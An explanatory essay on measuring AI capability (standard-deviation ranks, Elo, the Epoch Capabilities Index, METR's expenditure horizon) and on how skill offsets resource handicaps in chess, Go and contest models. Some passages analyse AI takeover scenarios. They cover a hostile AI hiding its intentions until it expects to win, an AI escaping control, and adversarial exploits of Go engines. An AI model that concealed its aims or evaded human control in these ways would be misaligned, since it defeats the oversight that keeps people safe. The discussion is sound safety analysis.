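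Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever system scores highest, the frontier developer can win it every year even as its lead shrinks towards zero. Fogelson and colleagues leave such cases outside their theorems because the reward depends on competitors' performance as well as the developer's own. The harm from some dangerous skills depends instead on reaching a fixed level of ability. If a system becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, a developer on a small budget can create that danger by reaching that level, even if better systems exist elsewhere.

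In Yudkowsky's account of evolution, a larger brain may bring better thinking, and better thinking may bring more descendants, but either step can happen without the other. John von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses as an example of extreme human intelligence, had one child. A graph of thinking ability against brain size would not show how many descendants a person had.

The worth of a unit can also change while the measure stays the same. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a test that records how often an AI system misbehaves. More capable systems can do more damage each time, so expected harm can grow even as the rate falls towards its minimum of zero and the test alone suggests steady progress towards safety. If the rate halves every year while the harm from each incident triples, the expected harm per task grows by half every year.

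## Putting different domains on one scale

Elo ratings compare chess players with one another, and test scores compare systems that took the same test. Neither can show whether a chess engine is further ahead of people at chess than an AI programmer is at programming. Estimating an AI system's power requires such comparisons, because the system would use many skills at once. A useful common scale needs a unit that means the same thing in every domain. It must also extend beyond the best human, because arguments about superhuman AI concern that range. Finally, a gain on the scale must imply a gain in resources, such as money, labour or equipment.

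### Ranking AI among people

A percentile is the share of people someone outperforms. It works for anything people do, and the 99th percentile means outperforming 99% of people in both chess and cooking. But it can't go above 100, so an engine that barely beats the world champion gets the same figure as one that beats him easily. Rank among professionals has the same limit because no rank is higher than first.

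Standard deviations (SDs) measure distance from the average in units of the typical spread between people, and they have no maximum. If skill in a profession follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, each number of SDs corresponds to a rank. In a profession of two million people, the conversion looks like this:

| SDs above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | about 300,000th |
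| 2 | about 50,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | best of about 2 such professions |
| 6 | best of about 500 |
| 7 | best of about 400,000 |

The last three rows show how to extend a rank past the best human. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, imagines many Earths, each with two million professionals, and asks how many it would take to find someone as good as the AI. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), he guessed that a tenfold increase in effective compute would allow three times as many copies of an AI system, each 1.25 times as fast and ranked 20 times higher among professionals. An AI as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer, for example, would become as good as the 50th-best.

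He expects about six tenfold increases in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He supposes that a company starts the year able to run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which equals the labour of a million researchers, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. By the end of the year it would have 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, which equals the labour of four billion researchers, each as good as the best AI researcher from ten million Earths.

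Greenblatt prefers a version in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a little over one standard deviation (SD), perhaps 1.2, instead of a 20-fold better rank. His evidence comes mostly from exams with known human results. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and beat it by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. In competitive programming, three later OpenAI models each improved by about one SD with roughly ten times the relevant compute of the one before. The evidence from Go suggests faster gains, which Greenblatt puts at 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best.

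The two versions agree within the upper part of the human range and diverge beyond it. Going from 1.5 to 2.7 SDs above the median improves a rank about 20-fold, but going from 5 to 6.2 improves it a thousandfold. After six tenfold increases, the SD version puts the AI about 11 SDs above the median of a typical research field. That would make it the best of more than 10^21 Earths, compared with a million in the rank version. Greenblatt doesn't take the larger figure literally, because he thinks human variation doesn't extend past 7 to 9 SDs. He prefers SDs because of Go, where he believes the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths. Data about people can't show which curve is right beyond the human range.

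An SD is also not a common unit, because its size depends on how much people differ at the activity and on who is included in the comparison. An SD among professional programmers is a different amount of skill from an SD among everyone who has tried programming. The other two parts of the conversion, copies and speed, are more closely linked to resources because both are labour. Together they multiply labour by 3.75 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt argues that quality is also valuable in AI research, because the best researchers at a company get far more out of the same computers than the median researcher does. He allows that returns to quality might diminish sharply just beyond the human range, and that in some domains being 6 SDs better than the best human would make little difference.

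### Elo ratings without an opponent

A scale built without human comparisons would avoid the question of what lies past the best human. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) builds one from single-player games. The researchers trained agents of many sizes on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons and monsters. Each agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels. For every pair of agents, the higher score on a level counted as a win, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to these results, converted them to Elo, and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

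Tenfold more training compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Elo was much easier to predict than the raw game score. A line fitted to Elo ratings from smaller training runs predicted the win rate at ten times the compute to within about 6 percentage points, while the same method predicted raw scores poorly in both games. After another tenfold increase in compute, the line overestimated Elo by about 80 points.

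Both slopes are close to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for chess, but Jones's Hex players gained 520, so the slope is not the same for every game. The difference in skill that an Elo point represents also varies between games. If one agent scores 101 on every level and another scores 100, the first wins every comparison and the gap between their ratings has no limit. If luck moves both scores up and down by 50, the same average lead produces a gap of only a few Elo points.

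Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the same point with two job applicants. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. Employers who can detect a difference of 1% will nearly always hire her, which gives her a far higher "job Elo". Employers who notice only differences of 50% will hire the two almost equally often, so her Elo lead nearly vanishes although she is as productive as before. A given Elo gap therefore implies the same chance of winning in every domain, but not the same difference in productivity. Zheng and colleagues concede that their ratings have no direct meaning in terms of the task.

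### One index from many benchmarks

Psychologists use a close relative of Elo to mark exams. In item response theory, each question acts as an opponent with a rating of its own, and the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The research group Epoch AI applies this to AI models and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

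score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, the same differences in capability produce larger differences in score.

Two models can be placed on one scale without having taken all the same tests. Suppose model A has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart A and B are, and their other scores then show how far apart the easy and hard benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible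 model-benchmark pairs. The published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

As with Elo, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Under the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor, though that factor differs between benchmarks. This is narrower than Epoch's description of the scale as linear, in the sense that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

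The index has no maximum, but it can separate the best models only while some benchmarks remain hard for them. It can be related to resources through time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of time horizon, so the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 implies a 16-fold increase. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. This correlation was observed mostly on software tasks, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will last.

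A single number per test-taker cannot reproduce the benchmark results of both people and AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzle benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. One 2026 attempt to add nine human groups to the index, from average adults to committees of experts, produced a single scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

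The same analysts then fitted four scales, which predicted held-back scores much better than a single scale did. By September 2026 the best models were above every human group on the science scale. They had probably passed average humans but not experts on the abstract puzzles, and were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on long practical tasks. The science result is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmarks reward wide recall and every model since 2023 on that scale is above the human experts. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and specialists scored 43%, but this doesn't mean the model is a better chemist.

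The data were thin even for four scales, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairs. The analysts therefore had to assume in advance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs ended with a different placement of the human groups.

Differences between AI companies also suggest that capability has more than one dimension. Ho and colleagues found that, relative to their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on one for interpreting images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These are more useful than the general figure for estimating power, since a system that excels at hacking but fails at puzzles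 could still be dangerous.

### Two definitions from theory

Benchmarks cover only the tasks that somebody has thought to test. Two older proposals try to define skill for any task at all.

Yudkowsky's, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), treats skill as the ability to hit small targets. List every possible outcome, put them in order of how much the agent wants them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimisation power in bits is

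bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

A thief who opens a lock with a four-digit code has found the one right combination in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. Twenty bits is about one in a million. Measuring in bits extends the idea of rank from people to possible outcomes, so it needs no human comparison.

To use this measure, an observer has to know what the agent wants and how to count outcomes, and there is no agreed way to count them. If a game of chess has three equally weighted outcomes, a win is worth 1.6 bits, but counting every possible sequence of moves gives a different answer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, adds that the observer also needs the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. Otherwise, someone who wants the sun to rise gets credit for the sunrise. Nobody can write down these probabilities for an agent acting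 in the whole world. Even where the number of bits is clear, it has no connection to resources, so the thief's 13.3 bits are the same whether the safe holds $10 or $10 million.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter average performance instead. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

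intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that no program can compute K, so people can only approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a purely theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

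The weights are a problem even in theory because the length of a program depends on the programming language, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and chess engines would score as more intelligent without playing any better. The score also depends almost entirely on performance in environments that take at most 100 bits to specify, although almost all environments take more. Earth's economy and politics are one complicated environment among infinitely many, so an agent could become much better at acquiring money there with hardly any change in its score.

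### A scale in dollars

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that starts from resources. Give a person and an AI agent the same budget for the same task, covering labour, computing and experiments, and compare the results. At present agents usually do better on small budgets and worse on large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the person catches up, and beyond it humans are the better buy. METR (2026), in a survey of such measures three days later, defines it as the largest x for which

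s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

where s_A and s_H are the scores that the agent and the human reach by spending x.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes since 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors, checked their answers against an AI's estimates from the code, and concluded that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models work on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each model.

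Two of the models found no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of that gain. People had put around $250,000 of labour into the contest, so the agents' contribution was small. Repeating the runs would not have multiplied it. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement, most of which the first run has already found.

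The figures depend heavily on what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes one horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost the ranking of the two models reverses. METR thinks its estimate of human effort could be far off in either direction, and is probably too low.

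Dollars are the same unit in every domain, whereas the other measures here need an arbitrary choice to put domains on one scale. The horizon is an amount spent, which differs from the amount saved. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% gain for $500 and then gets stuck, while people need $2,500 for the same gain. The horizon is $2,500 and the saving is $2,000. Neither figure measures what the gain is worth, which depends on who uses it. A faster training method might be worthless to a hobbyist but worth millions to a company about to train a large model.

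The horizon is also undefined when an agent beats people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. METR notes that we can still divide the human cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost. In the example above, that ratio is five. The ratio can't be used for results that no human team could reach at any price.

### Whether general capability has a scale at all

A graph of AI progress needs a vertical axis on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability, and Lewis thinks no existing measure supplies one. He argues that the search for a common scale has failed because test scores are connected to capability only indirectly. A score reflects the skill tested, and that skill contributes to whatever people care about. Both links must be almost exact to preserve the size of the gap between two systems, but loose links are enough to preserve their order, so the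 system with the higher score is probably better. For example, the footballer Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional, but the best players can win many times the trophies and earnings of the rest.

Lewis criticizes the curve in the ECI's formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores just as well, so the data don't determine how large the gaps between models are. Lewis grants that this makes little difference to the broad trend. He worries more that designers aim new benchmarks at the current generation of models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and that alone might account for the apparent acceleration of AI progress that year, although he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

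Time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis finds its implications absurd. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so the logarithm of time horizon would be closer to what people mean by capability. A commenter replied that the ECI and time horizon express the same thing in different units. That is roughly true, but it doesn't settle which unit to use, and the same question remains open for Elo and Bradley–Terry strength.

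The argument is convincing against statements such as "twice as capable in general", but it is weaker when someone has a practical use for the unit. An employer who pays by the hour may well, and reasonably, value the jump from 293 to 719 minutes more than all the earlier ones, because it makes a full day's task feasible.

Some comparisons remain meaningful even if Lewis is right. One system can be better than another, and people can often tell a large gap from a small one, just as they can agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. The chance of winning a particular contest and the cost of reaching a particular result also remain meaningful. For a question such as whether AI makes cyberattacks worse, Lewis would look at incidents and insurance premiums before any capability score. He considers economic measures the least bad summary of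 AI as a whole. They already count resources, so they need no conversion, but they show a change only after it has happened. Extrapolating them is also no safer than extrapolating other measures. A commenter on the essay observed that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current pace, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

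## How much material a stronger chess player can give away

Ratings and test scores mostly describe contests between sides with equal resources. Conflicts outside games are seldom equal, so it would help to know how large a disadvantage in resources a given lead in skill can offset. Chess allows a direct measurement, because the stronger player can start without some of their pieces, a material handicap called "odds". If the two players then score half the points each, the missing pieces are worth as much as the gap in skill.

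Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king, so a player who gives up the queen starts with 30 against the opponent's 39.

### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal tried this against the chess engine Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. titotal is a casual player, at about 1100 on the scale of the international chess federation (FIDE), and gives Stockfish 14's rating as 3549. By Elo's formula, an 1100 player should score about one point in 1.3 million games against it.

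Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and two out of four without its two bishops. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed roughly another 30 games to get a first win, a win rate of about 2%. Stockfish won all of the few games it played without a knight.

titotal's method was to avoid gross blunders and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. Each even exchange makes the extra queen count for more. Once both sides have lost all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, and a lead of 30% has become a lead of 50%.

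A rook nominally counts for only one point less than two bishops, yet it helped titotal far less. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game, so the early fighting is between equal forces. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, gives revised values for pieces in their starting positions. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1, a knight is worth 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Two bishops are then worth 7, much closer to a queen than to a rook, which matches the pattern titotal found.

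The samples are tiny. A player with a true win rate of 20% would win exactly two games out of four about 15% of the time, so the 50% figure could be far off. But luck can't explain nine wins out of ten by a player whose expected score was one in a million.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity's fight against a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, where the details of the amateur's plan don't matter because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that the amateur wins with an extra queen, and that at some level of disadvantage a task becomes too hard for any intelligence. An AI caught early might face all the world's armies while it still depended on people for electricity and servers. With enough resources, a weaker AI under human control might also defeat a stronger one that had escaped control.

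titotal conceded that the experiment says very little about how big the "queen" would have to be in a real conflict. Human generals have won while heavily outnumbered, so 30% more people would not be enough. Hidden information, new technology and betrayal also favour the cleverer side.

### Engines trained to give away pieces

Critics objected that Stockfish isn't built for games like these, and they turned out to be right, as later results showed. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, the engine that lost the 2025 championship final to Stockfish, to play without a knight, a rook, a queen or several pieces at once. Anyone can challenge these bots on the chess site Lichess, and the bots had played a million games by December 2025.

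In 2024 a Leela network trained for odds games started each game without a knight in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the result as 14 wins for Leela, 2 draws and 2 losses. Another account gives 19 wins, 3 draws and 2 losses, and reports that Lenderman began to play too fast after ten games. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only 3 of 21 such games against grandmasters and lost 10.

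Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, did no better than Lenderman. He played 16 games against Leela with an extra knight, at three minutes plus two seconds a move, and won one, drew two and lost 13, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela, without a win. With an extra rook, Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

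Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* totals the results of the blitz games that Leela played without a rook against top-50 grandmasters from February 2025 on. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The opponents' average rating was 2714, so Leela's 75% score corresponds to a rating of 2909.

The Jerusalem event, in November 2025, was a stricter test. Nineteen strong players met at a chess club and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela gave a rook in 31 games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166. Leela's performance rating was 2321, while it ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Players who beat it had a move accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with over 90%.

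In March 2026 the volunteers offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes per player, so the organisers allowed an extra second a move. Players then played more than 400 further games before Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14.

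Results from casual games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning stop playing or choose a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing play more games. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, and a commenter suspects that they resign early because the games are unrated. The essay's guess is that these effects inflate ratings estimated from such games by a couple of hundred points. Prizes reduce this bias by giving players a reason to play on.

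Even with a deduction of that size, Leela is far better than Stockfish at this kind of game. In April 2025, Leela without a queen was about even with a 2150-rated player at ten minutes plus five seconds a move. By Elo's formula, an 1100 player would score one point in about 420 games against it, whereas titotal won nine out of ten against Stockfish. Leela still loses if it gives up enough material. One commenter on the Leela data, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, won within about ten attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. titotal was right that some handicap is always too large, but the experiment made that handicap seem much smaller than it is.

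### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary engine picks its move by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. This works well when the sides are level. But an engine playing without its queen loses to best play whatever it does, so the assumption gives it little basis for choosing between moves, and it may exchange pieces, which helps the opponent.

Suppose such an engine can either set a trap or exchange rooks. If it sets the trap, 60% of real opponents fall into it and lose, and the other 40% see it and win quickly. After the exchange, the engine loses slowly to all but the 5% who throw the game away. The trap is therefore the better move against real players, even though both moves lose to a perfect player and the trap loses faster.

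The volunteers changed Leela's neural network as well as its search. Ordinary networks had learned from games that started with full sets of pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that these networks evaluated positions with missing bishops as if the bishops were still there. The new networks learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games in which one side started with fewer pieces against a program that imitates human play. The two sides never swapped colours, so the networks learned handicap play for one colour and human mistakes for the other.

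The search had a stranger problem, which was that more thinking could make it worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often Leela beat a fixed opponent without its queen:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

An ordinary search spends more and more of its time on the opponent's good replies. If it looks long enough, it finds the answer to every trap and abandons even the traps that a person would fall into. Joshi's search examines the opponent's replies in the usual way up to a set number, then freezes the proportions in which it chooses them. The simulated opponent therefore keeps blundering at the same rate while the engine's own moves continue to improve. The change gained the bots about 150 Elo points against humans online.

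The same assumption can weaken an engine in ordinary chess. When Joshi had an engine play itself, with each side assuming a very weak opponent, both sides took risks with objectively bad moves, and the share of draws fell sharply. Giving a handicap is therefore partly a different skill from playing level games, and ratings from level games don't measure it. This is how Stockfish can beat Leela in the championship and still be much worse than Leela at playing without a queen.

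Human weakness may be only part of the explanation. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid exchanges against any opponent, including engines, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

### Time limits and the value of a piece

The table gives the rating at which a human would score half the points against Leela. FIDE and Lichess ratings come from different pools of players, so they have separate columns.

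| Leela gives up | Time per player | FIDE rating to break even | Lichess blitz rating to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 min | 2850 | – |
| Queen | 1 min + 1 sec a move | 2550 | – |
| Queen | 3 min + 2 sec | 2350 | – |
| Queen | 5 min + 3 sec | – | 2550 |
| Queen | 10 min + 5 sec | 2150 | – |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 sec | 2614 | 2860 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 sec | 2909 | – |
| Rook | 5 min + 3 sec | – | 3050 |
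| Rook | 90 min + 30 sec | 2400 | – |
| Knight | 5 min + 3 sec | – | 3200 |
| Knight | 90 min + 30 sec | 2600 | – |

Most of these are 2025 estimates by Kaufman, who helps run the bots. The versions of Leela also differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

Thinking time can substitute for pieces. The rating a human needs to beat Leela without its queen falls by 700 points when the time limit goes from one minute to ten minutes plus five seconds a move. A player with an extra queen mainly has to avoid mistakes, and more time lets a human check each move for traps. Leela usually moves within seconds at any time limit and would gain much less from thinking longer. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone strong enough to win at a long time limit must have some shorter limit at which the match is even.

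Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz results prove nothing because players make silly errors too easily in fast games. Kaufman replied that a bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. In the Jerusalem report, the difference when Leela gave up a rook was about 600 points, from 2909 in blitz to 2321 in long games. Part of that difference comes from the opponents, because when Leela has a bad position it allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger players refuse. Its performance rating is therefore higher against stronger opponents. Against the Jerusalem players rated 2150 or higher it was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 500 points.

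An extra piece also makes up for a larger rating gap when the players are stronger. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that a knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level. He was rated about 2400 and broke even when he gave a knight to students rated 1800, a gap of 600 points. He said an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 player, and an 1100 player could give one to a 900 player. For average eight-year-olds, he estimated that a knight was worth perhaps 50 points.

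Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one knight rarely decides the game. In a simple model, mistakes shift the material balance by a random amount during the game, and whoever is ahead at the end wins. If the shift has a standard deviation of 3 points, a player who starts a knight (3 points) ahead wins 84% of games, equivalent to a rating lead of about 290 Elo points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same player wins only 62% of games, equivalent to a lead of about 80 Elo points.

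*Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) estimated the average values of pieces from three million positions in Lichess games between players rated 1200 or higher. After adjusting for the players' ratings, an extra knight was worth 195 points, a rook 311 and a queen 650. These values are for the middle of a game, so they are not directly comparable with Kaufman's, but they show that a piece can be worth much less than 1,000 points.

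By Kaufman's figures, an 1800 player can give a knight to a 1400 player, who can give one to an 1100 player, so a game in which an 1800 player gives an 1100 player two knights should be roughly fair. In titotal's result, when Stockfish, rated 3549, gave an 1100 player two bishops, it only broke even. Adding handicaps is crude, but it suggests that a good club player might have done as well as Stockfish.

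### Go handicaps and blind spots

In Go, the weaker player gets a head start by placing extra stones on the board before the game. The main developer of KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, thinks it can give the best professionals about two stones at tournament speed, and perhaps three or four to weaker professionals or in very fast games.

KataGo's training includes games in which one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, so it learns something about exploiting a weaker opponent, but that opponent is always a copy of itself. KataGo's developer believes that strong human players are better than it at giving handicaps of more than six stones, because they know what weaker humans find hard. KataGo, like Stockfish, would then be stronger than these players in level games but worse than them at giving a large handicap.

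KataGo can also lose level games to much weaker players. In work published in 2023, researchers trained a program solely to beat it. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, a win rate that would normally mean a lead of 600 Elo points, but human amateurs could easily beat the program. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a top engine without a computer's help during play.

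Amateurs beat the attacking program, the program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick, so no set of Elo ratings fits these results. Developers have since trained Go engines against such attacks, but researchers have found new ones that work.

Leela's handicap bots have weaknesses too. In the forum thread about Nakamura's rook match, Pablo Restrepo, rated about 2080 on Lichess, reported 14 blitz games of his own with an extra rook. He lost nine and drew five, as many draws as Nakamura had. In the drawn games he posted, he blocked the position with pawns and moved his pieces back and forth until the game was drawn by repetition. He scored two and a half points, whereas his expected score under Elo's formula, with the break-even rating above 3000, was about a twentieth of a point.

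Stockfish misjudges similar blocked positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents one that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White, although people easily recognise it as a draw because White's extra pieces can't get through. The essay argues that Stockfish easily beats every human despite such weaknesses, and that an AI with weaknesses of its own could still win a fight for control of the future. This argument is convincing as long as nobody knows how to exploit the weaknesses. The researchers who beat KataGo had a copy of it to practise against, which opponents in a real conflict might not have.

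### From the board to other conflicts

Chess leaves out many of the ways a clever side could use its skill. A player can't win over the opponent's pieces or invent new ones, and both players know that the game has begun. Critics of titotal pointed out that a hostile AI would have good reason to hide its intentions until it expected to win, in which case it might never have to fight from the equivalent of a queen down. titotal's argument is about an AI that people catch early, and handicap games can't show how likely early detection is.

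In other ways chess is unusually favourable to the more skilled side. The rules are fixed, the whole board is visible, and Leela's networks could learn from hundreds of thousands of games against opponents that imitated humans. An AI that planned to seize control of a company or a country would have no comparable record of past attempts to learn from, although it could study a great deal of other human behaviour.

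Leela's opponents also had to play without computer help. A player with an extra rook and Stockfish on a phone would beat Leela practically every time. People in a real conflict would use whatever AI tools they had, so the relevant skill gap is between the hostile AI and people using those tools. The tools only help if they are reliable and don't aid the hostile AI.

The handicap results are most useful as a warning that estimates of a safe advantage can soon be out of date. In the nineteenth century, players thought a rook was about the most that anyone could give an experienced club player. In early 2024, the Leela bot playing without a queen was evenly matched with players rated around 1800 on Lichess in games of five minutes or more. About a year later, with the same handicap but better software, it was competitive with FIDE masters in blitz. Anyone who had used titotal's games to decide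 how large an advantage is safe would have been badly wrong within two years.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends a few games against Leela to people who assume that structural advantages usually beat intelligence. Its author doesn't think the results settle whether developers can contain a powerful AI while using it for research, because that dispute is largely about whether people could tell good research from research that only looks good.

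Practice helps the side with more material. One commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games against Leela, which played without a queen, but learned how to play against it and had a winning record after about 70 games. Xiong also had a losing score on his first day. Both could lose games without lasting harm while they learned, which people may not be able to do against an AI that keeps whatever it wins.

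## How a margin in skill becomes a share of resources

The handicap games give an exchange rate between skill and material, but only for chess. Economists and military analysts have looked for more general rules. In the simplest case, a skilled side fights one contest against a richer side, and the rule describes how much skill it takes to offset a given advantage in resources. In other cases, the more skilled side gains a little in each of many small contests, or wins a prize that goes only to the best performer. A lead of 35 Elo points means a 55% chance of winning an even game. Depending on how a contest pays out, that lead can be worth five cents on the dollar or nearly everything the other side owns.

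### Contest functions

The economist Gordon Tullock studied "rent-seeking", in which people spend money to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing anything. His contest function gives each side's chance of winning from what the two sides spend. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first side's chance is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

With *r* = 1, the contest is a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. As *r* approaches zero, it turns into a coin toss that money can't influence. As *r* grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, therefore treat *r* as a measure of noise, with a low value meaning that luck matters more. They also give a version for sides that differ in skill:

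p = a·x^r / (a·x^r + b·y^r)

Here *a* and *b* measure how effectively each side uses its resources, *x* and *y*. If the resources are equal, they cancel, which leaves a/(a+b), the Bradley–Terry formula. Elo's formula gives the same predictions, so it describes a ratio contest between sides with equal resources. Chess is such a contest because both players start with the same pieces and usually the same time.

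Suppose one side would lose ten contests for each one it won at equal resources, a deficit of 400 Elo points. To draw level, it needs (x/y)^r = 10, which means having 10^(1/r) times its opponent's resources. Conversely, a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources needs a lead of 400 × *r* Elo points to draw level.

| Exponent *r* | Resources needed to offset 10 to 1 odds | Elo lead needed to offset tenfold resources | Chance of winning with equal skill and tenfold resources |
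|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 200 | 76% |
| 1 | 10 times | 400 | 91% |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 800 | 99% |

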